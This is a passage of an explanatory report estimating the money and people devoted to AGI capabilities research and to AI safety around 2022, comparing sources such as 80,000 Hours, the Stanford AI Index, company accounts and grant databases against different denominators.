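# The share of global resources going to AGI research and AI safety around 2022, and forecasts of its growth

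## AGI research, AI safety and how their share of resources is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. No such system existed in 2022, but a small number of companies were trying to build one, and AI developers overall were spending billions of dollars a year on more powerful systems. About 400 people worked full time on preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI, with total funding of tens of millions of dollars a year. Spending on both efforts was a very small share of the world economy, which produced roughly 100 trillion dollars' worth of goods and services that year.

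Nobody keeps accounts under the headings "AGI" and "AI safety". Anyone estimating the totals had to decide which companies, projects and people to count under each, and reasonable people decided differently.

### What counts as AGI research

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more powerful. Some of it is openly aimed at general intelligence, and much of the rest might contribute to it by accident. For example, a recommendation algorithm, which picks the next video or product a user sees, has a narrow task, and hardly anyone expects it to grow into an AGI. But the engineers who build it use neural networks and specialised chips, as AGI developers do, and the advertising money it brings in may fund a research laboratory at the same company. The algorithm therefore counts towards AGI research, at least in part, if work is classified by its effect, but not if it is classified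 by its purpose.

In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, written for the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2022) estimated annual spending on AI capabilities at between $1 billion and $340 billion. He was unsure which AI research advances dangerous capabilities, and whether to count better hardware, data collection, general improvements to research, or anything that raises future investment by making the economy grow.

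Official statistics count a very wide range of work as AI research. According to the National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), a report on American research, US companies with ten or more domestic employees did $37.0 billion of research and development (R&D) in AI in 2022, about 5% of their total R&D. Companies in the information industry accounted for 43% of the AI total, and makers of computers and electronics, including chips, for another 22%. The rest includes $894 million at finance and insurance firms, $769 million at makers of motor vehicles and parts, and $218 million at drug companies. The total would include a bank's work on fraud detection, which few people would call AGI research. The $37.0 billion figure is also less precise than it looks, since more than half of it comes from statistical adjustments for companies that did not answer the survey.

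### What counts as AI safety

AI safety here means work meant to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of control over humanity's future. Technical AI safety is research on the systems themselves, while non-technical AI safety includes governance, policy, strategy and advocacy. Many people use the term more broadly, for example to include work on keeping self-driving cars from hitting cyclists or removing racial bias from hiring tools. Counts that include such work are larger and measure something different.

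Even the narrow definition leaves room for judgement. Hilton counted only people who worked directly on the problem, so he left out people still training for a career in the field and his own time spent writing about it. He was unsure whether to count support staff, such as a safety organisation's operations team, but thought such doubts mattered less than the errors in his data.

Robustness research, which tries to make a system behave reliably when it meets unusual inputs or deliberate attempts to fool it, is harder to classify. It is clearly relevant to safety, but it also makes products more useful, which gives AI companies a commercial reason to do it. A reader of Hilton's article argued that robustness and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) would lead companies to deploy more AI sooner, and that companies would fund this work whether or not anyone worried about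 extinction. Hilton replied that a world without such research did not seem safer when he tried to imagine it. Both acknowledged that they were relying on intuition.

People can classify the same robustness team's salaries as either safety or capabilities spending. An estimate that treats a company's whole budget as capabilities spending implicitly includes the cost of its safety staff.

### The denominators

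A share is one quantity divided by another, and the choice of the quantity underneath matters as much as the choice on top. Four denominators are in common use:

- world output, the total yearly value of goods and services produced in the world;
- world spending on research and development;
- all investment in AI;
- all AI researchers.

World output in 2022 was $102.9 trillion, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. That series converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates.

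*Global R&D and International Comparisons*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), puts research and development spending across 47 economies at $3.1 trillion in 2022. The United States accounted for 30% of the spending and China for 27%. Research and development here means creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge, from basic science to the development of new products.

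The world spends about 2% of its output on research. This compares the $3.1 trillion from NCSES with the World Bank's estimate of world output in *ICP 2021*, $152.4 trillion for 2021. Both are in purchasing power parity (PPP) dollars, which allow for the fact that a dollar goes further in a poor country than in a rich one. Dividing by $102.9 trillion would give 3%, but that figure for world output is not in PPP dollars. In *End of Year Edition*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the same result, 1.99% for 2023. They warn that many countries have no recent data. Where a figure was missing, they assumed that the country's ratio of research spending to output had not changed since it was last known.

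The table shows how the choice of denominator affects the share. It divides Hilton's estimate of spending on reducing the worst risks from AI, around $50 million in 2020, by three 2022 totals. The shares are useful only as orders of magnitude, because the years do not match and the PPP row mixes PPP-adjusted and unadjusted dollars.

| Denominator (2022) | Size | $50 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
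| World output, market exchange rates | $102.9 trillion | 0.00005% |
| World research and development, PPP | $3.1 trillion | 0.0016% |
| US business research and development in AI | $37.0 billion | 0.14% |

The share in the bottom row is nearly 3,000 times the share in the top row, although the amount of money is the same in both. A share of world output measures how much of its resources humanity gave to the problem, while a share of total AI spending measures how the field divided its spending between making systems powerful and making them safe.

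The denominators also grow at different rates. World output grew by about 15% between 2022 and 2025 on the World Bank's figures, so a large change in a share of world output comes almost entirely from the numerator. By contrast, Our World in Data's 2023 article *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* shows that corporate investment in AI was about 30 times as large in 2021 as in 2013, after adjusting for US consumer prices. If safety spending had stayed level over those eight years, its share of AI investment would have fallen to about a thirtieth of its 2013 value. AI investment also differs from research spending because it includes company acquisitions, which may fund no new research.

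### Counting people and guessing at money

Many people who work on AI safety also teach, study or hold another job, so they are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-time researchers count as one. Statistical agencies also use FTEs for science in general. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *Researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants* describes one such indicator, with definitions from the OECD's Frascati Manual, the standard handbook on research statistics. The indicator covers research and development workers of every sort and does not show how many of them work on AI.

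The usual way to measure spending was a Fermi estimate, a rough figure made by multiplying several guessed quantities. Hilton, for example, estimated world spending on advancing AI capabilities from the expenses of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. He looked up its 2020 expenses, which were around £1 billion. He then guessed that DeepMind accounted for about 10% of the world total, given the many AI companies in the United States and the large effort in China. Dividing £1 billion by 10% gave him £10 billion.

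The estimate depends on the assumed 10% share. It doubles if the true share was 5% and halves if it was 20%. Hilton knew this and gave the wide range quoted above. For the upper end he used the whole AI sector's 2021 revenue, which measures what customers paid and is a poor guide to what companies spent on making systems more capable. He also made an error at the lower end. He wrote that even $1 billion would be around 100 times the amount spent on reducing risks, but it is only 20 times his own figure of $50 million. His central guess of £10 billion gives a ratio of more than 200. Capabilities spending was still much the larger of the two, but the exact multiple is not very reliable.

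### Why anyone wanted the numbers

Much of the demand came from people deciding where to work or give money. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per unit of resources. Hilton wrote mainly for people who had spent some time on the 80,000 Hours website but did not otherwise know the movement, though he hoped its members would also find the article useful. The article rated AI risk on scale (how much is at stake), solvability (how far more work would help) and neglectedness (how few resources the problem already receives). The headcounts and budgets were used for the neglectedness rating.

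The argument from neglectedness is about what one more person or dollar would add. In most fields the easiest and most valuable work gets done first, so each addition achieves less than the one before. In a simple model of this, progress on a problem equals k log R, where R is the resources already committed and k is a number that depends on the problem. The next dollar then adds about k/R, and every 1% increase in resources produces the same amount of progress. If k were the same for both fields, adding $500,000 to a field with $50 million would achieve as much as adding $100 million to a field with $10 billion, because each is a 1% increase.

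The weak point is k, which combines the importance of the problem with how well it responds to effort. If effort achieves nothing, k is zero and a small R is no reason to work on the problem. Low spending may even be a bad sign, if informed people have looked at the problem and found nothing useful to do. Hilton judged AI risk "moderately tractable", but said that he was highly uncertain and that other people's assessments varied enormously.

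One of Hilton's readers argued that AI safety researchers cannot run randomised trials to find out whether their work reduces the risk. The work might even do harm, by speeding up AI development or making ordinary AI companies look respectable, so k in the model could be negative. Arden Koehler, who edited the article, answered that people who aim at a goal generally move things towards it, despite some mistakes. She accepted that the difficulty of telling what works made the problem less tractable, but did not think this decisive. Another reader thought Hilton was too pessimistic about policy. The article said that nobody yet knew which policies would be useful, but this reader pointed out that governments could already ask for one measure it recommended, which was to keep an advanced system in a closed test environment until its makers were confident it was safe.

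The model may also fail for very small fields. In the model, the first dollars are the most valuable, but a new field has few experienced people to train newcomers. Hilton named mentoring as a bottleneck in AI safety, which had barely existed ten years earlier. If a newcomer takes up a senior researcher's time, they may add less than k/R implies until the field has grown enough to train its own recruits.

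### The setting in 2022

Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, already existed when people made these estimates. OpenAI had offered one, GPT-3, to software developers since 2020. But most of the public had never used one before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone could talk to through a web page, on 30 November 2022.

Most estimates of resources "around 2022" date from the months just before or after ChatGPT's release, and their data are often older. Hilton's article, published on 29 August 2022, uses 2020 figures for safety spending and DeepMind's expenses and 2021 figures for industry revenue. His dollar figures therefore describe the field one to two years before ChatGPT.

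## Money and people in advanced AI development, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, money reached AI through company takeovers, venture capital and the budgets of a few research laboratories. The broadest totals, which cover almost any company with an AI product, are about a hundred times larger than the narrowest, which cover only the companies that were trying to build AGI.

### Corporate investment in AI

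The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, part of an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $146.7 billion in 2020, $276.1 billion in 2021 and $189.6 billion in 2022. The drop in 2022 was the first since the series began in 2013. Private investment, the part that comes from venture capital and similar financing, fell by 27% to $91.9 billion, also its first fall in a decade. About half of that private investment ($47.4 billion) went to companies in the United States and $13.4 billion to companies in China.

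The figures come from Quid, a data company that tracks investment in more than 8 million companies. Quid keeps adding companies to its database, so later editions of the AI Index give higher totals for the same years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* raised the 2022 total to $235.0 billion, and its *AI Index Report 2026* raised it again to $253.3 billion.

| Edition | Corporate investment, 2021 | Corporate investment, 2022 | Fall | Private investment, 2022 |
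|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $276.1 billion | $189.6 billion | 31% | $91.9 billion |
| 2024 | $337.4 billion | $235.0 billion | 30% | $103.4 billion |
| 2026 | $360.7 billion | $253.3 billion | 30% | $113.0 billion |

The estimate for 2022 is now a third higher than when it was first published. Acquisitions account for about three quarters of the increase in the 2022 total between the 2023 and 2024 editions. The fall from 2021 to 2022 is almost the same in every edition, so the series is more reliable for the trend than for the level.

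### What the investment totals include

Corporate investment here consists of mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings of shares. The two largest deals of 2022 were the $19.8 billion takeover of Nuance Communications, which makes speech recognition software, and the $17.2 billion takeover of Citrix, whose software lets employees work remotely. The five largest acquisitions came to $56.9 billion, or 30% of all corporate AI investment in 2022, according to figures Stanford HAI published in 2023. Most of that money went to the companies' previous shareholders, who could spend it on anything.

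The other categories are just as broad. The largest private investment of 2022 was $2.5 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese electric car maker, and one of the largest public offerings was by Jahez, a Saudi food delivery company. Medicine and healthcare attracted more private investment than any other field, at $6.1 billion. Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff started in 2021, raised $0.58 billion, which was the third-largest private AI investment in the United States that year but only 0.6% of the world total.

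The 2023 edition of the AI Index sorted private AI investment into 25 fields, but none was for companies developing general-purpose AI. The 2024 edition was the first to give separate figures for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Stanford HAI reported that generative AI companies raised $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly nine times as much as in 2022. The 2022 figure must therefore have been a little under $3 billion, or less than 3% of private AI investment. Generative AI is the closest category in the AI Index to AGI research, though the two are not the same.

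The totals also exclude companies' internal research, their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) and public funding, according to Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026). Companies listed on a stock exchange are excluded too, although this boundary is blurred, since Nuance and Citrix were both listed until they were acquired. The totals therefore omit what Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on their own salaries and computers, as well as the budget of DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

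Government money matters most in China, where officials set up investment funds to support favoured industries. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is an average of nearly $8 billion a year, compared with $13.4 billion of private investment in China in 2022.

The AI Index total is thus too high as a measure of AGI research in some respects and too low in others, and the errors do not cancel out predictably. It is best read as a measure of business interest in AI.

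### Roser's argument from small resources

In a 2023 article for Our World in Data, Max Roser used the AI Index to argue that AI had improved quickly even though, until recently, its funding and number of researchers were limited. Both then grew, with investment rising by the factor of about 30 mentioned earlier. Roser concluded that AI would probably keep improving rapidly because it now had far more money and researchers.

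Roser's figure of 30 looks too high on the data now available. All three editions of the AI Index above give $14.6 billion for 2013, which makes the 2021 total between 19 and 25 times as large, depending on the edition. Unlike Roser's figure, these multiples are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 16% over the period, so the increase after inflation was between 16 and 21 times. Roser probably used an earlier edition. His argument depends only on the increase being large, which it still is at 16 times.

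Research may have grown less than investment did. Roser also reported that the number of AI publications had doubled in a decade. If publications are the better measure of scientific effort, that effort grew about twofold while investment grew about twentyfold, and much of the extra money went to acquisitions and products that use existing methods. Our World in Data adjusted the investment figures for inflation with a general consumer price index because no index exists for AI. But some important AI technology became much cheaper over these years, so a dollar of AI investment in 2021 bought more computing than the adjusted figures imply.

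Roser's conclusion also depends on how progress responds to resources. In the simple model described earlier, every doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. A twentyfold increase is a little more than four doublings, so it would produce further progress, but far less than twenty times as much. Roser did not use such a model and claimed only that the development would continue to be rapid.

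### What OpenAI and DeepMind spent

OpenAI and DeepMind were the best-known companies with the stated aim of building AGI. OpenAI did not publish full accounts, so its figures come from the press. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Is Losing a Flabbergasting Amount of Money on ChatGPT*, repeats a breakdown from the business magazine *Fortune*, which put OpenAI's expenses in 2022 at $544.5 million:

- computing and data, $416.45 million (76%);
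- staff, $89.31 million (16%);
- other operating expenses, $38.75 million (7%).

Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI spent or lost about $540 million. Al-Sibai describes the figure, which comes from the technology news site The Information, as OpenAI's spending. Taylor (2023), in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*, cites the same outlet but describes the amount as OpenAI's loss, and puts its revenue at $28 million. If expenses were $544.5 million and revenue was $28 million, the loss would have been about $517 million. Under either account, spending was between $540 million and $570 million. Taylor adds that the loss had doubled in 2022, which implies a loss of around $270 million in 2021.

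DeepMind's figures are more reliable because, as a British company, it has to file accounts. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reports turnover of £826.2 million and a profit of £43.8 million for 2020, which implies costs of roughly £780 million. That is well below the £1 billion or so that Hilton used for the same year. DeepMind did spend about £1 billion in 2022, when its 2023 accounts show administration expenses of £1,010 million and turnover of £1,081 million.

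DeepMind probably spent more in 2021 than in 2022. Its employee costs fell by 39% in 2022, according to Minster Community Post's *Alphabet's AI lab, DeepMind, cut employee costs by nearly 40% in 2022* (2023), so they were about 1.6 times as high in 2021. Staff had long been one of its main expenses. A single year's spending is therefore an unreliable basis for larger estimates.

DeepMind's turnover came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research and development. Its profit depended on how much Alphabet decided to pay, so its expenses are a better measure of its research effort. Those expenses may still understate the resources its research used, if Google supplied it with computing power below cost. OpenAI spent more than four times as much on computing and data as on staff, while DeepMind's staff alone cost £473 million in 2019.

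DeepMind's expenses in 2022 were $1.25 billion, at about $1.24 to the pound. Adding OpenAI's expenses brings the total to $1.8 billion. This includes the cost of safety researchers and administrative staff, so it slightly overstates what the two companies spent on capabilities research.

### Testing the 80,000 Hours estimate

In his estimate for 80,000 Hours, Hilton assumed that DeepMind's 2020 expenses were 10% of world spending on capabilities. He chose DeepMind because its main goal was to build powerful, general AI systems, so he expected most of its spending to advance capabilities in some sense, though he acknowledged that it also did safety work. His result was £10 billion, or about $13 billion at 2020 exchange rates. With costs of £780 million, the same method gives £7.8 billion, or about $10 billion.

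Hilton's lower bound of $1 billion a year is about what DeepMind alone spent in 2020, so it could only be right if every other company and university contributed nothing. His upper bound of $340 billion is too high because it is the revenue of the whole AI sector. He presented the two figures as limits, and the true value was very unlikely to be near either.

The 2022 figures allow a rough check of the 10%. If DeepMind's $1.25 billion was 10% of the total, the world spent $12.5 billion on AI capabilities that year. OpenAI accounts for $0.5 billion of this. Google's other AI teams, Meta, Microsoft, Chinese companies, universities and start-ups would together have had to spend the other $10.7 billion, about twenty times as much as OpenAI.

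On a strict definition, which counts only organisations that were openly trying to build AGI, it is hard to find twenty more that spent as much as OpenAI. DeepMind's expenses were 70% of the combined total for DeepMind and OpenAI. Generative AI companies raised a little under $3 billion of private money in 2022. Adding all of it to DeepMind's expenses gives about $4 billion, of which DeepMind's share is 30%. This comparison is loose, because companies do not spend all they raise in the same year and because it omits work inside the large technology companies. It still suggests that 10% is too low a share for DeepMind and £10 billion is too high a total.

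On a wide definition, the error is in the opposite direction. DeepMind's expenses equaled only 3.4% of the $37.0 billion that American businesses spent on AI research and development in 2022, and that total excludes all other countries. Hilton's guess falls between the two results and is reasonable for someone who wants to count the large technology companies' general AI research but not a bank's fraud detection. Spending on capabilities was then probably between $4 billion and $37 billion a year, and most of the uncertainty comes from the definition.

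### Counting capabilities researchers

Estimates of headcounts have the same problem. People comparing AI development with AI safety have often claimed that 100,000 or more researchers work on capabilities. Stephen McAleese, who estimated the size of the AI safety field in 2022, objected that only those who advance the state of the art should count. Someone who adapts an existing model to sort insurance claims is an AI researcher by many definitions, but their work does little to bring AGI closer.

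Conference attendance gives some idea of the larger number. Stanford HAI counted 59,450 attendees at 13 major AI conferences in 2022, counting people once for each conference they attended. The three large conferences on machine learning in general, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, had 28,610 between them, with about 15,530 at NeurIPS, the largest of the 13. More than 12,000 of the attendances were at two robotics conferences, and about 1,090 were at FAccT, a conference on AI ethics. But many researchers do not go to any of these conferences in a given year. A world total of 100,000 is possible if most of them attended none, but attendance does not confirm it.

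Laboratory headcounts are far smaller. ITPro reported that DeepMind employed over 1,000 people at the time of its 2020 results. OpenAI's staff bill of $89.31 million would pay for about 300 people at an average cost of $300,000 each, or about 150 at $600,000. The two companies therefore had perhaps 1,200 to 1,300 employees in total, some of whom were lawyers, recruiters or safety researchers. Including similar teams at Google, Meta, Microsoft and the leading Chinese companies would probably bring the total to several thousand.

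The comparison with safety depends heavily on which total is used. For each of the roughly 400 people in AI safety, there were about 250 capabilities researchers if the total was 100,000, and about ten if it was 4,000.

Good evidence supports McAleese's view that a small group did most of the work at the frontier. In 2022 companies produced 32 significant machine learning models and universities produced three, according to Stanford HAI. Training the largest models already cost millions of dollars, which most researchers could not afford. But the frontier also depends on work done elsewhere. 442 authors from 132 institutions wrote the tasks for BIG-bench, a set of tests developers could use to measure large language models' progress. Chip designers and university researchers who publish new training methods also contribute, but a strict count leaves most of them out. A fair comparison would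 apply the same rule to safety researchers, excluding those whose work has not advanced their field.

Hilton's estimate of spending is compatible with the claim of 100,000 researchers only if most of them were students, academics and others with small budgets. If the world spent £10 billion on capabilities and DeepMind's 1,000 people accounted for £1 billion, about £9 billion remained for the other 99,000, or £91,000 each to cover both pay and computers. That is believable for a university researcher, but not for an engineer at a large American technology company.

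Another approach is to count the projects trying to build AGI. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to identify all of them and found 45. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) and found 72 active projects. Some of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

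These surveys classify work by its purpose, so they leave out companies that improved AI without aiming at general intelligence. A count of the projects they list gives very small groups the same weight as DeepMind and OpenAI. The surveys are useful mainly for showing that the ambition to build AGI extended beyond two or three companies. They do not show how many people were working toward it or how much funding they had.

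### Shares of world output

The table divides each amount of money by 2022 world output, which was $102.9 trillion. World output was smaller in 2020 and 2021, so the true shares for those years were slightly higher. The rows overlap and should not be added together. Unlike research spending, acquisitions and share purchases are not part of world output, so the percentages for corporate investment indicate only its size relative to world output.

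| Measure | Amount | Relative to world output |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the AI sector, 2021 (Hilton's upper bound) | $340 billion | 0.33% |
| Corporate AI investment, 2021 (2023 edition) | $276.1 billion | 0.27% |
| Corporate AI investment, 2022 (2026 edition) | $253.3 billion | 0.25% |
| Corporate AI investment, 2022 (2023 edition) | $189.6 billion | 0.18% |
| Private AI investment, 2022 (2023 edition) | $91.9 billion | 0.09% |
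| US business research and development in AI, 2022 | $37.0 billion | 0.04% |
| World spending on AI capabilities, 2020 (Hilton's central estimate) | about $13 billion | 0.013% |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2022 | about $2.9 billion | 0.003% |
| DeepMind's expenses, 2022 | about $1.25 billion | 0.0012% |
| OpenAI's expenses, 2022 | $0.54 billion | 0.0005% |

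## Money spent on AI safety up to 2022

In 2014, two organisations did almost all the world's work on AI safety, and together they spent $1.75 million. Yearly spending reached about $40 million by 2019 and passed $100 million in 2022. Most of the money came from a handful of rich donors, and some came from AI companies that employed their own safety researchers. A few people calculated these totals by adding up budgets and grants, each in a different way, so some of the apparent growth comes from changes in method.

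### Estimates for 2014 to 2020

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest article by Sebastian Farquhar of the Global Priorities Project, covers the earliest years. Farquhar listed the organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines and added up their budgets. The total was $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, spent almost all the 2014 money.

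Farquhar tried to count money when researchers did the work, which could be years after a donor announced the grant. For example, he assumed that researchers who won grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in 2015 spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. For researchers at companies, he guessed how much of their time went to safety and priced a full year at $300,000, including overheads and computing. A researcher who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI could therefore cost about ten times as much in his figures while doing the same work. Several key researchers moved to companies in 2016, so part of the doubling in spending that year reflects higher salaries.

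Other writers usually give Farquhar's total as about $9 million. In *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI alignment*, Critch used Farquhar's database to count $5 million a year for technical research and $4 million for related efforts such as recruitment. The typical technical project had $100,000 a year. World output was then around $75 trillion, so the $9 million total gives the percentage in Critch's title. The gap between $9 million and $10.5 million matters little, since Farquhar called his 2017 data "a very loose guess".

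80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement gave $40 million to AI safety in 2019, about a tenth of the $416 million they gave to all causes. Most of the $40 million probably came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a foundation that mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. 80,000 Hours averaged the foundation's grants over 2017 to 2019, because many of them were large and lasted three years or more. It then added a share of the $30 million a year that it guessed other donors gave to building up the movement and to longtermist causes, meaning those intended to benefit people in the distant future.

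The averaging was necessary because a single large grant could distort one year's total. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017. Together these were more than three times what Farquhar expected the whole field to spend that year. Spread over three years, the OpenAI grant comes to $10 million a year. That is a quarter of the 2019 estimate, unless 80,000 Hours removed the grant in one of its minor adjustments. If the grant was included and mostly helped OpenAI build more powerful systems, the estimate for safety spending falls to about $30 million.

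80,000 Hours also valued the labour of people working on AI safety at $43 million a year, guessing $100,000 per person. It warned that the $100,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten. Adding the $43 million to the $40 million would count some money twice, because grants paid many of these people's salaries.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put spending on AI safety at between $10 million and $50 million a year. Hilton's estimate for 2020, around $50 million, is at the top of that range. It does not independently confirm the 2019 figure, since both come from 80,000 Hours.

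Estimated spending rose from $6.56 million in 2016 to $40 million in 2019, an increase too large for differences in method alone to explain. But the exact growth rate is unreliable, because Farquhar included company researchers and 80,000 Hours counted only donations.

### Grants in 2022

The most detailed account of AI safety spending in 2022 is McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023). It covers work on reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks, but not work on fairness, privacy, jobs or disinformation. McAleese used the main funders' grant databases to estimate how much each had given to AI safety.

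| Fund | Main source of its money | AI safety grants in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Dustin Moskovitz | $73 million |
| FTX Future Fund | FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange | $32 million (to August) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $7 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Individual donors and Open Philanthropy | $5 million |

These amounts add up to $117 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave 62%. The reasons why the field had so few funders come later.

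Unlike Farquhar, McAleese counted a grant in full in the year the funder made it. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, $11 million to last five years. McAleese counted all of it in 2021, although the centre would have spent about $2.2 million a year. A few large grants can therefore greatly change a year's total. McAleese found that Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, more than six times the median of about $257,000.

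Some funds also gave money to other funds. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, received about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy, about half from direct donations and the rest from other institutions. A grant from Open Philanthropy that the Long-Term Future Fund then passed on would appear in both funds' databases. McAleese avoided counting this money twice by subtracting such grants from Open Philanthropy's total. The correction is small, at $2 million (40% of $5 million).

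### The FTX Future Fund

FTX set up the Future Fund in February 2022. At launch, the fund said it hoped to give at least $100 million that year across all its causes and could give up to $1 billion. Open Philanthropy's grants to all causes had averaged about $260 million a year from 2017 to 2019, so the Future Fund might have become the larger funder within a year.

By the end of June the fund had given about $20 million to AI safety projects, and by August about $32 million. The largest grants included $5 million to Ought, a non-profit, to build an AI research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million to a Cornell University mathematician for work on the theory of alignment (making AI systems do what their users intend). The fund also gave $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers on when machines would outperform people. It accepted about 4% of applications.

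FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund closed. Recipients had to return many of the grants made after 11 August in the bankruptcy process. McAleese therefore left out grants made after 1 August. His $32 million figure may still be too high, because he took it from the fund's list of grants and could not tell how many the fund had paid.

Excluding the Future Fund reduces the 2022 grant total from $117 million to $85 million. Expected funding fell by much more. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, written in October 2023, estimates that expected longtermist funding fell by potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some of that would have gone to other causes, such as preventing pandemics.

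### Safety teams inside companies

Grant databases do not include what AI companies spent on their own safety researchers. McAleese estimated this spending as what the teams would cost if they were non-profits. He multiplied the number of people in each team by their typical salary and then doubled the result. The doubling covers payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions, which add about 30% to a salary, as well as offices, travel and some computing. The tax returns of two non-profits guided his choice of multiplier. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

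| Company | Safety team | Salary | Cost per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture, a London start-up | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

His total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Multiplying the midpoint of each team's range by the cost per person gives nearly the same total, $30.5 million. His cost per person for Anthropic does not follow his own rule, which would give $720,000 (twice $360,000), but correcting it would add only about $3 million.

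The range for the total is narrower than the $12 million to $72 million obtained by adding up the companies' lowest and highest values. McAleese used Guesstimate, an online tool that draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and repeats the calculation many times. If it draws a large team for DeepMind, it may draw a small one for Anthropic, and the errors partly cancel. But they would not cancel if he had underestimated every team for the same reason, for example by using a stricter definition of safety work than the companies did.

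McAleese thought $32 million was probably too low, because a company such as OpenAI would spend much more on computing than a non-profit. According to press reports of its 2022 accounts, OpenAI's total expenses were about six times its staff costs. If the same ratio applied to safety research at OpenAI and the other three companies, the multiplier would be six instead of two and the total nearly $100 million. That is probably too high, since training large models and running ChatGPT took a great deal of computing unrelated to safety research.

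The model may also have a smaller error in the opposite direction. McAleese made it in 2023, when OpenAI had 1,268 employees according to LinkedIn. OpenAI's spending on staff in 2022 would have paid for a few hundred employees, so its safety team may also have been smaller that year.

The $32 million and the four funds' grants add up to $149 million. McAleese also allowed about $1 million each for members of Giving What We Can (people who have promised a tenth of their income to charity), other individual donors, and academic research that the main funders did not pay for, bringing the total for 2022 to about $150 million.

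### A higher guess

In a hasty comment on an online forum for effective altruists, one writer estimated that AI safety spending in 2022 was $200 million or more. The estimate included about $65 million for Open Philanthropy, $5 million for the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister funds, $100 million for FTX and $50 million for company safety teams. These amounts add up to $220 million, but the Open Philanthropy grants listed in the comment total $78 million, which would bring the sum to $233 million.

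Most of the difference from McAleese's total comes from FTX. The commenter put FTX's funding at $100 million, excluding its investment in Anthropic, but gave no list of grants. McAleese's $32 million came from the database of FTX's fund, so it is better evidence of what the fund had given by August. If the $100 million included promises that FTX never kept, it measures what the field expected to receive rather than what it received.

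A second commenter, who worked at Open Philanthropy, thought the total should include part of the foundation's spending on longtermist community-building, such as programmes that introduce students to these ideas. Its grants for AI safety and community-building totalled about $155 million in 2022. The commenter suggested counting 75% of the community-building money and arrived at $115 million, but mistakenly applied the 75% to the AI safety grants too. Counting all of the AI safety grants, which McAleese put at $73 million, and 75% of the remaining $82 million gives about $135 million. Adding the first commenter's figures for everyone else brings spending on AI safety in 2022 to close to $300 million on this wide definition.

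### Academic research outside the field

All these totals leave out most university research that might help with AI safety but isn't labelled as such. For example, academics study how to make AI systems robust and how to see what goes on inside them, and some of their results may also apply to AGI. Leech, then a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that this research was worth at least about as much as the work effective altruists counted.

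Leech's model counts capabilities research that also makes present systems safer, and research aimed directly at making them safer. He multiplied each by the proportion that would carry over to AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that half of academic AI research is on capabilities and a tenth of that also helps with present-day safety. If another 5% is directly about present-day safety, and a tenth of all present-day safety work carries over to AGI, the share relevant to AGI safety is (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1), or 1%.

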